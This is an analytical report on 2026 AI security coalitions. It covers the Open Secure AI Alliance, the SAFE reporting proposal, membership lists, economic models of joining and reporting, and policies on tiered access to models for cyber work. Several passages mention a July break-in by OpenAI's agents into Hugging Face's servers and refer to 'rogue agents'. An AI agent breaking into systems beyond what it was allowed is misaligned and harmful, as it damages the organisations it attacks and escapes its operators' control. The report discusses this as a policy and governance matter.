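OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how the access levels differ. When asked to write an exploit demonstrating a published flaw, the ordinary version of GPT-5.5 declines or offers safer help, such as a scanner for vulnerable software. The version for vetted defenders writes the exploit and also analyses malware. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which comes with stricter checks, will run the exploit against a live target.

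Hugging Face was evidently outside this scheme in July, because OpenAI added it after the break-in. OpenAI also encouraged other defenders to apply.

Anthropic, whose models had refused the work, widened its own scheme in October. According to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), the basic tier covers incident response and malware analysis, and individuals as well as organisations can apply. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is quick for a routine application but slow in an emergency, since the agents' whole attack, inside Hugging Face's systems and elsewhere, took less than five days. In *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary*, World Wide Technology, a partner in the Alliance, advises companies to get a vetted account before the next incident.

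These schemes deal with refusals much better than with dependence. Anthropic warns that approved users may still have some requests blocked. It normally requires customers in the programme to let it retain their data so that it can watch for misuse, although some are exempt and it plans to let others store the data in cloud systems they control. It can also narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. According to an earlier version of Anthropic's page, eligibility depends partly on an organisation's legal environment, including the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over access, so a hospital with honest staff might still be turned away because of the laws in its country.

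Anthropic has also started to offer the results of its strongest models without direct access to them. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes security products that run the model in the background and return only a patch or an alert, so users cannot ask for an exploit. This suits routine repairs but would help less with an investigation like Hugging Face's, in which the team had to keep asking new questions about an attack it did not yet understand.

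### Three claims in one

Nvidia's launch statement moves quickly from Hugging Face's difficulty to a request to governments. It joins three claims that need separate evidence:

- Defenders need a model that will not refuse legitimate work.
- That model must have open weights.
- Governments should not restrict open weights.

The incident is good evidence for the claim about refusals because it shows that filters can obstruct a real investigation at a bad moment. One case cannot show how common the problem is, but the competition data suggest that it was not isolated.

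The Hugging Face case only partly supports the claim that the model must have open weights. Using GLM 5.2 solved the company's problem at once and kept its data in-house. A vetted account, arranged in advance, might have avoided the refusals but would probably have meant sending the logs to the provider. A developer could also install a closed model on a customer's own machines under contract, which would protect the logs without releasing the weights publicly. Open weights were therefore Hugging Face's best option that week, but this does not show that they are essential, as Nvidia claims.

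The incident is very weak evidence about what governments should do. A government has to compare everything defenders would lose from a restriction with everything attackers would lose, and Hugging Face's experience is only one example of a defender benefiting. A restriction's effect also depends on which models it covers. A rule on future, more capable models would leave defenders with GLM 5.2, though they would fall behind as attackers' tools improved. An American rule might not stop a Chinese company from publishing its weights.

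Nvidia objects specifically to "blanket restrictions", and many narrower limits are possible. For example, developers could reduce a model's hacking ability before they publish it.

### Moonshot's cut to Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, Moonshot removed security training from the open-weight version of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3. According to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company had noticed that the model got steadily better at exploiting software as training continued. It traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and to security exercises in the later stage of training, when the model learns by trial and error. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

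Moonshot then used an internal test of exploiting recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, to compare versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro trained with and without the material. The version trained with it solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version, trained without it, solved 81%. The older Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

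The comparison shows that a developer can give up some capability to lower the risk of misuse, but in this case doing so achieved little. The cut doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, yet the released model was still far better at hacking than the one it replaced. Someone with the right data and enough computing power could probably train some of the lost ability back in.

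Moonshot aimed to avoid extending what attackers could already do, a more modest goal than making a harmless model. It said the released version remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Maier points out that outsiders cannot check this because the comparison rests on Moonshot's own test.

Such a cut also hurts defenders, because a security team uses the same skill to find out whether a flaw in its own software is dangerous. The security researcher Katie Moussouris made this point in June about the demand that Anthropic fix Fable's safeguards. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that she saw no way to fix them without making the model less useful for defence.

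The Alliance says developers should pair openness with strong safeguards and rigorous evaluation, but its launch statement does not specify a test that a model must pass before its developer publishes the weights. Moonshot, which is not on Nvidia's list of partners, set itself such a test.

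## What economic theory predicts about joining and reporting

Moonshot tested and weakened its own model without joining a coalition. Any company can improve its security alone in this way, so one that joins must expect some further benefit. Economists have modelled what that benefit might be and when members will keep their promises.

### The decision to join

Potoski and Prakash, in *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, treat voluntary programmes as clubs, an idea they take from the economist James Buchanan. A club provides a benefit that members can share without using it up and that outsiders cannot have. They study ISO 14001, an international standard for managing a company's effects on the environment. Any factory can cut its pollution, but only a certified one can advertise the certificate, as one manager they interviewed did by flying an ISO 14001 flag from the factory's flagpole.

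Companies decide whether to join by comparing the benefits and costs they expect, according to Prakash and Potoski, in *The Voluntary Environmentalists*. For an AI security coalition, a company joins if:

R + I + T > F + C

R is the value of the coalition's good name, I is influence over policy and standards, and T is access to tools or information. F is the cost of fees and staff lent to the coalition, and C is the cost of complying with its rules. The comparison includes only what depends on membership, so if a company would have bought better monitoring anyway, that spending is not part of C.

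T is close to zero for the Alliance, because anyone can download open software without joining. T was large for Project Glasswing, whose partners could use an unreleased Anthropic model. The Alliance's launch statement sets no duties, so C is zero, and even a small gain in reputation or influence makes joining worthwhile. The theory therefore predicts many members. The Alliance passed 120 members within eight days of its launch, according to SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026).

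### Joining without complying

A coalition has a problem if companies can get its benefits without following its rules, because C then drops out of the comparison and a company joins whenever R + I + T exceeds F.

Suppose membership in a hypothetical coalition is worth $1 million, the fee is $100,000 and following the rules would cost a typical company $2 million. A typical company that intends to follow the rules would lose $1.1 million by joining, so it stays out. A company that plans to ignore the rules gains $900,000, as does one that already follows all of them. The companies that join are therefore those that already follow the rules and those that plan to ignore them, and neither group changes its behaviour.

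Adverse selection occurs when a scheme attracts the members with the most to hide or the least to offer. Members free-ride when they benefit from a reputation that others earned. Both problems can get worse over time, because each careless member makes the coalition's reputation less valuable and gives careful members less reason to keep spending.

Checks on members can restore the link between benefits and conduct. A member then complies if C is less than the chance of being caught multiplied by what it would lose if caught. ISO 14001 accepts companies with poor records and seems to have no way to punish members who break its rules, but it requires annual audits. Potoski and Prakash conjecture that outside audits deter deliberate cheating. Setting up the required system and having it audited costs from $25,000 to more than $100,000 per site, which may also put off companies that only want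 to be seen as members.

### One company's accident and everyone's reputation

Club theory explains why a company might want a good name, but not why coalitions often form after accidents. In 2002, Andrew King, Michael Lenox and Michael Barnett suggested that companies in an industry share a "reputation commons". A commons is a resource, such as a fishery, that many people use and any of them can damage. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, by Barnett and King, gives some evidence for the idea. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, for example, General Motors lost more of its market value than the company making the recall. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, an executive at the rival oil company Amoco complained of having to "live with the sins of our brothers".

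The damage spreads because outsiders cannot easily tell careful companies from careless ones. Governments also find it simpler to treat an industry as a whole. When American officials could not establish which companies had filled toxic waste dumps, the government charged all chemical producers for the clean-up. A major crisis makes the problem worse because the public starts to notice smaller errors it would previously have ignored. Companies that were content to act separately may then see a reason to cooperate.

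The American chemical industry's safety programme, Responsible Care, fits this account. The industry's trade association started it in 1989 in response to the public's poor opinion of chemical companies, as Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes. (A later section covers the statistical tests of its effects.)

A shared reputation gives companies a motive to cooperate, but each also has a reason to leave the work to others. *The Benefit of Collective Reputation* (Neeman, Öry and Yu, 2017) models two firms that sell under one brand, so that customers cannot tell their products apart. Each firm is tempted to rely on the other's investment in quality, which makes a good reputation harder to establish in the long run.

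An industry's worst performer may matter most to its reputation. *Weak links and the management of reputational interdependencies* (2014), a study of European chlorine companies trying to recover from accusations that they were unsafe, treats an industry's reputation as a "weak link" good, meaning that the least careful company largely determines every company's reputation. A coalition can do little to make that company more careful if it isn't a member.

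This is a problem for the Alliance because the agents in the July break-in belonged to OpenAI, which had not joined. The Alliance could not raise OpenAI's standards, but it could help its members look different from OpenAI by presenting them as open and on the side of defenders. The reputation commons therefore explains why a coalition might form that summer. It does not imply that members would become more careful, because they can also protect themselves by persuading the public to blame somebody else.

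### Heading off a law

Companies may also regulate themselves to prevent government regulation. In the standard model, which John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett built in 2000, citizens can get a law passed only if they first pay to organise a campaign. Companies move first and can voluntarily improve enough that the campaign isn't worth the trouble.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a law would be worth $10 million to citizens and a campaign for it would cost them $4 million. If the companies do nothing, citizens campaign and gain $6 million after costs. If the companies volunteer improvements worth slightly more than $6 million, the law would add less than $4 million, so citizens don't campaign. They are slightly better off than if they had, and the companies avoid a stricter law.

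In this example, the companies offer improvements only because citizens might campaign for regulation. If a campaign cost $11 million, citizens would never start one and the companies would have no reason to offer anything. If it cost only $1 million, the companies would have to offer improvements worth more than $9 million to prevent it. Self-regulation can therefore bring real improvements when the threat of regulation is credible, but companies will promise little if the threat is weak.

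Experiments suggest that companies may be able to avoid a new law by taking fairly small voluntary steps. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* tested how voters, activists and government officials responded to voluntary environmental programmes. Relatively modest programmes dissuaded all three groups from seeking much stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in an industry took part.

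In club theory, as Potoski and Prakash note, membership does little to distinguish the best companies if every company belongs. A coalition that wants to impress customers should therefore be selective, while one that wants to prevent a law should try to recruit every company. The Alliance's rapid growth looks more like the second strategy, but the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic weakens that strategy, because a legislator worried about the most capable models would still have to deal with the companies that make them.

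### Why companies keep security information to themselves

SAFE, the Alliance's draft reporting scheme, depends on companies telling each other about their failures. *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security* (Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn, 2003) models a simpler case in which two firms share what they learn from their security spending. Each firm chooses how much to spend, and some of the benefit passes to the other.

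Suppose each firm would spend $10 million on security if it were alone, and that half of what a firm spends also protects its partner if the firm shares. In the simplest version of the model, each firm can then spend about $6.7 million, receive about $3.3 million worth of protection from its partner and be as safe as before. But if one firm stops sharing, its partner must spend $10 million again. Half of this still protects the firm that stopped, so that firm needs to spend only $5 million. The partner gains nothing by continuing to share, and once it stops too, both firms spend $10 million again.

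Gordon and colleagues show that two firms both benefit if someone can enforce information sharing at no cost, but share nothing if each chooses for itself. Even with enforced sharing, a coalition can benefit its members without making them more secure. In one of the paper's examples, a firm that receives information cuts its own security spending so far that its chance of a breach rises slightly, from 0.185% to 0.194%. The firm still benefits because its savings exceed the increase in its expected losses.

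The model leaves out some of the strongest reasons not to share information. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislation to Facilitate Cybersecurity Information Sharing* adds that companies worry about breaking privacy or antitrust law, helping competitors, and losing sales or stock market value. Organisers can also leak information. *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information* (Gal-Or and Ghose, 2005) recounts that in 2003 a security firm cut ties with CERT, a government-backed reporting centre, after accusing it of passing details of software flaws to third parties.

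Gordon and colleagues cite a 2002 survey in which about 48% of respondents said their company notified no one after a security incident. Fewer than 10% said it notified an Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a type of industry body the US government had encouraged companies to set up for this purpose. This fits the model, although some of the companies may not have belonged to one.

Gal-Or and Ghose are more optimistic because they account for how customers respond. If sharing makes customers trust a whole industry's products more, every firm can sell more. One firm's decision to share or invest then encourages its competitor to do the same, and the gains are greater for large firms and in more competitive industries. A firm that commits first can lead the other to follow. Firms acting separately still share less than is best for society, because they ignore some of the benefit to competitors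 and customers.

These results depend on how customers react. If customers respond to a company's report by switching to its competitor, sharing information is much less attractive. Free-riding can also return when shared information lowers a competitor's cost per sale, because the competitor can then cut its prices. AI companies sell similar services to many of the same customers, so they have reason to fear both outcomes.

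### A report worth $5.95 million

Private and shared interests in reporting can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a coalition has 120 members and one has an incident that nobody else knows about. Reporting it would cost that company $1 million in staff time, legal risk and embarrassment. The lesson would be worth $50,000 to each of the other 119 members, or $5.95 million in total.

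Reporting would cost the company $1 million and save the others $5.95 million in total. The company receives none of that benefit, so it does not report.

All 120 members might still vote for a rule requiring everyone to report. If each had one such incident, each would pay $1 million for its own report and gain $5.95 million from the others' reports. But each company would prefer to break the rule when it had an incident to report.

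In practice, some companies have more incidents than others. A company that runs thousands of powerful agents may have many failures to report, while one that only sells firewalls may have none. The companies with the most useful information are therefore likely to lose the most by reporting and learn the least from others, so they have a reason not to join.

A penalty for concealment can change whether a company reports an incident. If a concealed incident has a 20% chance of being discovered, the company weighs the $1 million cost of reporting against 20% of the penalty, so it reports only if the penalty is above $5 million. SAFE's draft includes no penalty for concealment.

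Gordon and colleagues propose a cleverer charge, under which each member would pay for the other members' losses, minus a fixed subsidy. The subsidy would equal the losses those members could expect if everyone shared fully and spent the right amount on security. In the invented example, staying silent would raise the company's expected charge by $5.95 million, so it would report. Nobody would have to prove that it had concealed anything. But the organiser would need to know every member's losses and chance of a breach, and no AI coalition comes close to knowing this.

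### What a safe harbour would change

A safe harbour lowers the cost of reporting rather than raising the cost of silence. Suppose $900,000 of the $1 million cost of reporting comes from fines and lawsuits that the report might lead to. A complete safe harbour would remove that amount and leave a cost of $100,000.

| | Cost of reporting | Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 20% | Penalty needed if the chance of discovery is 2% |
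|---|---|---|---|
| No safe harbour | $1 million | More than $5 million | More than $50 million |
| Complete safe harbour | $100,000 | More than $500,000 | More than $5 million |

The last column is closer to the position of a company with a near miss, which is easier to hide. Without a safe harbour, the penalty for hiding it would have to be enormous to get the company to report. The company still needs some reason to report if there is a safe harbour, but the ordinary embarrassment of being found out might be enough.

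Evidence from environmental law is less encouraging. About 25 American states protected companies from some legal consequences of violations they found in their own audits. Potoski and Prakash studied 3,709 industrial sites and found that those in states with this protection were no more likely than others to join ISO 14001. The sites in these states also spent about six percentage points more of their time out of compliance with air pollution rules.

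This does not show that the protection caused the violations, because states with more violations or more lenient officials may have been more likely to pass such laws. The protection was also incomplete, since the federal Environmental Protection Agency opposed it. An AI safe harbour could have the same weakness. If a regulator promised not to fine a company but the victim could still use the company's report in court, most of the $900,000 might remain.

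### Where the incentives help

A promise to share security tools is easy to keep when a company has already written them, because giving away copies costs almost nothing and may attract customers to its other products. The Open Secure AI Alliance says that when many organisations can build on capable models, competition extends to chips, applications and services. Several of its members sell these, so commercial interest could be reason enough for them to share tools.

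Buyers can also make membership more valuable. Potoski and Prakash report that Ford required its suppliers to obtain ISO 14001 certification. A supplier that refused risked losing a contract, which is a much stronger incentive than a slightly better reputation. A bank could similarly refuse to buy AI agents from any company outside SAFE. More suppliers would then join, but the bank would also have to ask for evidence of compliance, because otherwise they could join without changing their behaviour.

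### What competitors may agree

Competition (antitrust) law restricts agreements between rivals that reduce competition. Coalitions can usually share details of an attack or publish non-binding guidance, but agreements on prices or output carry far more legal risk. Gal-Or and Ghose's model supports this distinction. Firms that coordinate on security can make society better off, but customers lose if the same firms use their meetings to raise prices.

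An agreement to delay more capable models is a hard case for antitrust law because it restricts what companies sell, even if its purpose is safety. Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026) reports on a suit accusing the four companies of coordinating a slowdown that could harm paying subscribers. The same month, Gold (2026) reported an attempt to change the law in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

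AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. "Moat-digging" implies that the companies want protection from competitors. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, the Federal Trade Commission's chair, doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for regulation and an exemption at the same time, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*.

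Most coalition work does not need an antitrust exemption. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller argues that existing legal routes leave AI companies more room to cooperate on safety than the debate suggests. Sharing an incident report is much easier to defend legally than jointly postponing a product.

Penalties are more difficult, because in many industries, as Barnett and King note, antitrust law prevents a central body from controlling and punishing its members. If 119 companies fined a competitor $5 million, they would have to show that they were not simply trying to weaken it. Expulsion is sometimes possible, and the chemical industry's association threatened it under Responsible Care. But a company expelled from the Alliance would lose only a little reputation and influence, and could still download the tools. Governments, or buyers acting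 separately, are better placed to impose a serious penalty.

### Predictions to test

If these models are right, coalitions with few duties should grow quickly and attract many companies that sell security products, chips or services. Stricter coalitions should be smaller. The developers with the most incidents to report would avoid binding reporting duties unless they faced pressure from a law or a large customer. A frontier lab that joined SAFE early, without such pressure, would count against this prediction.

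Economic theory predicts that members will keep their least burdensome promises first. They should release existing software before paying for new work, and publish general guidance before describing their own failures. They should report near misses last. Voluntary effort should also weaken when the threat of regulation fades.

In these models, coalitions with outside checks and real penalties change behaviour more than those without. This prediction could be wrong, because the models describe companies that care only about money. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that security staff also share information informally through personal relationships, but they left this out of their model because such sharing is unpredictable and tends not to last. If companies regularly reported serious failures to a body that could not punish them, the theory should give these relationships more weight.

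## What the membership lists show

The membership lists fit the prediction that coalitions with few duties grow quickly and stricter ones stay small. Akrites, the strictest, started with 19 members. The Alliance started with 37 and had more than 120 eight days later. The open letter of August 2026, which binds nobody, grew larger still. OODA Loop's *We have a limited window* reported 116 signatories on the first day, and TechInformed's *OpenAI and 150 tech firms sign letter urging wider defensive AI access* later reported more than 150.

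This supports the theory only modestly, because the bodies also do different work. Many companies have an interest in AI security, but far fewer employ people who can repair widely used open-source code.

### Two lists of "inaugural partners"

Nvidia has used the label "inaugural partners" for two lists of very different lengths. The launch list of 27 July, which the Linux Foundation published in full, has 37 names, including Nvidia and the foundation. By 25 October, the list in *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance for AI Safety*, published by NVIDIA, had 122 names, made up of all 37 original partners and 85 newcomers.

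Amazon, Intel, Visa and the French model developer Mistral were not on the Alliance's launch list, although anyone who reads only the later version will think they were founders. Amazon had joined by 4 August, when SiliconANGLE reported that it was contributing software.

Press reports also differed on the number of founders. According to noze, first-day counts ranged from 27 to more than 40, and SiliconANGLE later wrote of "roughly two dozen". SiliconANGLE also named the asset manager BlackRock as a member on 4 August, but BlackRock is not on the October list. It may have left, or one of the lists may be wrong.

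The total of 122 also overstates the number of independent companies. Nvidia lists GitHub and Red Hat separately from their owners, Microsoft and IBM. The list also includes vLLM, which is an open-source program for running models.

### Who belongs to what

The table compares some of the main companies across five lists. The column for the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI) includes only the founding sponsors listed by noze. Others have joined since, including Meta, which had become a premier sponsor by early 2026, according to CoSAI's *Security Guidance & Thought Leadership*. The last column relies on press reports, which name only some of the letter's signatories, so "not named" does not mean a company refused to sign.

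| Company | CoSAI founding sponsors, July 2024 | Akrites founders, 25 June 2026 | Alliance at launch, 27 July 2026 | Alliance, 25 October 2026 | Open letter, from 27 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Meta | No (joined later) | No | No | No | Not named |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
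| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| IBM | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cisco | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Intel | Yes | No | No | Yes | Not named |
| AMD | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Hugging Face | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| SpaceXAI | No | No | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Mistral | No | No | No | Yes | Not named |
| CrowdStrike | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
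| Palo Alto Networks | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chainguard | Yes | Yes | No | No | Not named |
| Capital One | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Citi | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| JPMorganChase | No | Yes | No | No | Not named |

A "yes" in the Akrites column means that the company must provide at least one engineer, while a "yes" in the Alliance column means only that the company agreed to be listed. A large company can approve a listing within a week but can hardly change its security practices that quickly, so the Alliance's growth in its first eight days is evidence of its popularity, not of changed behaviour.

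The Nvidia and OpenAI camps overlap. Press reports name 23 signatories of the August letter, which OpenAI led, and 14 of them are also on the Alliance's October list. One of the 14 is Hugging Face, which signed the letter the month after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers. Reporters tend to name famous companies, so the share of all signatories on both lists may be smaller.

Nine companies were founding members of both CoSAI and Akrites. Five of them are on the Alliance's October list, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Chainguard, which sells hardened versions of open-source software, are not. Commentators have written a good deal about the absence of the three AI developers and apparently nothing about Chainguard's. Companies stay out of coalitions for many mundane reasons, and it is impossible to tell from the list alone which apply here.

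### The missing frontier labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not on the launch list, and SiliconANGLE reported on 4 August that they had not joined. The Stack found OpenAI and Anthropic still missing on 2 September, and none of the three is on the October list.

That list might be out of date, because Nvidia had handed the Alliance to the Linux Foundation by then and the number of names had barely changed since early August. But Goodtech's *NVIDIA confie son alliance de sécurité IA à la Linux Foundation* (2026) presented Canonical, the company behind the Ubuntu operating system, as a new member in September. Canonical is on the list, so Nvidia may have kept it up to date.

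Google is absent but may be partly represented by Wiz, a cloud security company on the October list that Google agreed to buy in March 2025. A subsidiary's membership would not commit Google's AI developers to anything, but it would let Google see the Alliance's work.

The three companies do cooperate on security elsewhere. They were founding members of CoSAI and Akrites and signed the August letter. In March they also joined Amazon, Microsoft and GitHub in giving $12.5 million for open-source security (Linux Foundation, 2026). Alpha-Omega, one of the two programmes that manage this money, is also providing the Linux Foundation's seed funding for Akrites. Nvidia says the Alliance builds on Akrites, so the absent labs are supporting work that the Alliance relies on.

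Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not all oppose open weights. The July letter against restricting open models, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Google and OpenAI signed late and Anthropic did not sign, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026). Meta signed early but is on neither of the Alliance's lists.

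Anthropic is the only company with a reported reason for staying out of the Alliance. The Stack wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attributed the decision to concern that people would turn open-weight models into weapons, and that he wanted mandatory safety tests for all AI models. This fits his wider argument, reported by Axios, that a developer cannot withdraw or update weights after releasing them. But Axios was writing about the open-weights letter, and The Stack may have applied a statement about that letter to the Alliance.

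OpenAI and Google had given no reason for not joining by late July, when noze could not tell whether the three had chosen to stay out, had not been invited or needed more time. Later coverage suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic chose not to join. The Stack wrote that Nvidia "failed to convince" them, and Goodtech said they had refused. Neither outlet quoted an invitation or a reply.

The gap limits what the Alliance can do about incidents like the July break-in. Kirkwood of Exabeam told Muncaster that the major frontier developers "need to be at the table". He is right about SAFE in particular, because a scheme for learning from rogue agents loses much of its value if the companies that run the most capable agents do not report to it.

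A few developers of large models, namely Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceXAI, have joined the Alliance. Microsoft is the only founder of the Frontier Model Forum to have done so. These three companies' conduct could show whether a developer with a lot to lose will report its own failures, but membership of the Alliance does not commit them to SAFE.

Nvidia says defenders need both open and closed models, which partly answers critics like Kirkwood because it suggests that the founders did not set out to exclude closed developers. The Open Secure AI Alliance invites any company, researcher or government partner to join, but the invitation requires nothing of the Alliance and gives closed developers no new reason to accept.

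### What the members sell

As a chipmaker, Nvidia has the most obvious commercial interest in the Alliance. Noze calls this interest direct and legitimate. Nvidia showed the same priorities in its statement for the launch of Akrites. Most founders wrote about overworked maintainers and faster repairs, while Nvidia's security chief, David Reber, praised open-source AI as the engine of American innovation.

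Several other members earn money from chips. Intel and Samsung make them, and Cadence and Synopsys, both founding members, sell the software used to design them. AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI chips, is on neither list, although OODA Loop reports that it signed the August letter. Intel also competes with Nvidia but joined, so rivalry alone does not explain AMD's absence.

Some observers who otherwise liked the idea worried about Nvidia's role. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation*, found it "a little troubling" that a single company largely directed a security consortium. Alan Shimel, who founded the publication that ran the article, had called for a neutral home soon after the launch. Vaughan-Nichols expects the September transfer to make it easier for companies to contribute, because they can do so without appearing to join an Nvidia project.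 The October list has about as many names as the one from early August, so membership does not yet reflect any such change.

Companies that specialise in security make up a growing share of the members. Only three of the 37 founders clearly fit this description (CrowdStrike, Palo Alto Networks and TrendAI), compared with about 20 of the 85 newcomers. The economic models predict this for a coalition with few duties. These companies know a lot about attacks and sell protection against them. Okta, for example, sells software that checks users' identities. According to SiliconANGLE, it gave the Alliance tools, based on its own protocol, for identifying agents. Other companies can use the tools freely, and Okta gains if its protocol becomes the standard.

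Many of the same sellers signed the August letter. Most of the vendors that signed it already sell AI security products, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Anthropic and 100-plus firms warn AI attacks are about to explode* (2026). TechInformed reports that 1Password, which makes a password manager, used the occasion to cite its product's links with OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools. John Gallagher, a vice president at the security company Viakoo, compared a developer that issues such a warning while releasing ever more capable models to "an arsonist selling fire extinguishers", though he accepted the letter's technical warning.

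OpenAI's own pledges lend this remark some support. SecurityWeek's *Tech, Cybersecurity Giants Unite Behind OpenAI-Led Cyber Defense Pledge* describes three that the company made separately from the letter. OpenAI offered cheaper access to its Daybreak Cyber models for public bodies, non-profits, open-source maintainers and operators of critical infrastructure. It also offered companies a way to test their defences with its models, and promised to keep publishing security tools and findings. The cheaper access could greatly help a water utility with no security budget, and it would also bring OpenAI a user.

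The warning could be true despite the commercial interest behind it. Nine days before the letter, three American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written scripts against a type of Siemens controller. They named water utilities among the sectors at risk.

Cloud and business software companies such as Salesforce, SAP, ServiceNow and Snowflake build AI into products they sell to other businesses. Open models appeal to them mainly because of cost and independence. The Linux Foundation argues that open models spare companies from paying frontier-model prices for routine work. Microsoft has invested heavily in OpenAI and Amazon in Anthropic, but both can also profit when their customers choose open models.

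Open-model developers have more at stake. Mistral, Nous Research and Reflection AI could lose much of their business if governments restricted open weights. Hugging Face hosts such models, so it would lose too. As the victim of the incident that the founders cited, it also has a good reason, which no other member shares, to want better incident reports from AI developers, whatever happens to open weights.

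Customers have the clearest interest in security itself, because they suffer the losses when a product fails. They make up a larger share of Akrites than of the Alliance. Citi, JPMorganChase and the telecoms operator Vodafone are three of Akrites' 19 members. On the Alliance's October list, about seven of the 122 names are customers: Capital One, Visa, DoorDash, Uber, Pinterest, SK Telecom and NTT. The Alliance therefore has few members that could use their buying power to make suppliers comply.

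The Linux Foundation, which relies largely on money from companies, gains another project to host. Its paying supporters include Nvidia, which belongs to the Alliance, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which do not. This may make it a fairer host than Nvidia was, but it also gives the foundation a financial reason to avoid offending any of them, which could matter if it has to publish an embarrassing finding.

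### Gaps that drew less attention

The August letter says that hospitals and water treatment plants are at particular risk. No hospital, water company or power company is on the founding list of Akrites or on either of the Alliance's lists. Such organisations often have few security staff and old equipment that they cannot easily take offline for repairs. Gallagher called the pace of repair in these settings "glacial". These organisations would be the hardest to help, and without them as members a coalition could easily build tools that only well-staffed companies can use.

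Any organisation can ask to add its name to the letter, but OpenAI states that submissions are subject to its approval. The length of the list therefore depends on OpenAI's choices as well as on how many organisations ask to join.

Chinese developers are also missing from the Alliance. The October list does not include Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba or Z.ai, whose GLM 5.2 model Hugging Face used in its investigation. The launch statement presents AI security as a choice facing "the United States and its partners", but it does not say whether Chinese developers may join.

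Their absence is a practical problem for an alliance that promotes open models, because Chinese companies make the best ones. Suppose an agent running on one of these models breaks into a company's servers. An Alliance member that ran the agent could report the incident to SAFE, but the model's developer would not have to answer the reviewers' questions about its training or fix the fault in the next version.

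## What the coalitions have produced

A company can join a coalition without doing any work, so tools, papers and repaired flaws are better evidence of effort than a membership list. But output is still several steps away from better security:

1. A coalition publishes a tool or document.
2. Companies adopt it.
3. They use it correctly.
4. Incidents become fewer or less serious.

Any of these steps can fail. A company might install software that restricts its agents, then allow so many exceptions that the agents can do almost anything. For coalitions that repair software, publishing means reporting a flaw to the program's maintainers, adoption means the maintainers release a patch, and correct use means users install it.

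| Body | Main output on the public record | Furthest step with public evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open Secure AI Alliance | Tools from at least 23 members and one joint draft | Published; some members use their own tools |
| Akrites | Thousands of reports received, no count of repairs | A process, with no public evidence of patches |
| Project Glasswing | 5,087 flaws reported to open-source maintainers | Adopted, for 629 patched flaws |
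| Coalition for Secure AI | Six recent guidance publications | Published |
| Frontier Model Forum | An agreement to share information | Signed; the exchanges are private |
| Open letter of August 2026 | The letter | Published |

No figures have surfaced for any of the six that show fewer or smaller incidents.

### The Alliance's tools

Nvidia's launch statement and its 4 August post, *AI Leaders Propose SAFE Guidelines for Cybersecurity Transparency*, together describe contributions from 23 of the roughly 120 members. Nvidia presented the August list as a selection, so other members may have contributed too.

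Much of the software is older than the Alliance. Five of the tools had been public for more than two years at the launch:

- SPIFFE/SPIRE, the identity standard that HPE contributes to;
- Safetensors, Hugging Face's file format for model weights;
- Garak, Nvidia's scanner for weaknesses in language models;
- PyRIT, Microsoft's toolkit for automated test attacks on AI systems; and
- Cedar, Amazon's language for writing rules about what an agent may do.

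IBM and Red Hat's signed patches come from Lightwell, which dates from May 2026 and so did not depend on an alliance that formed two months later. The two companies backed Lightwell with $5 billion and 20,000 engineers, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Hugging Face has offered Safetensors to a different organisation, the PyTorch Foundation, which looks after a popular AI software library.

A smaller group of tools appeared around the launch. Nvidia released NOOA, its framework for building agents, and on 4 August Mistral released Shieldstral, an open-weight model that flags unsafe content. Nvidia gives no release date for several others, such as Capital One's VulnHunter, which looks for security flaws in code.

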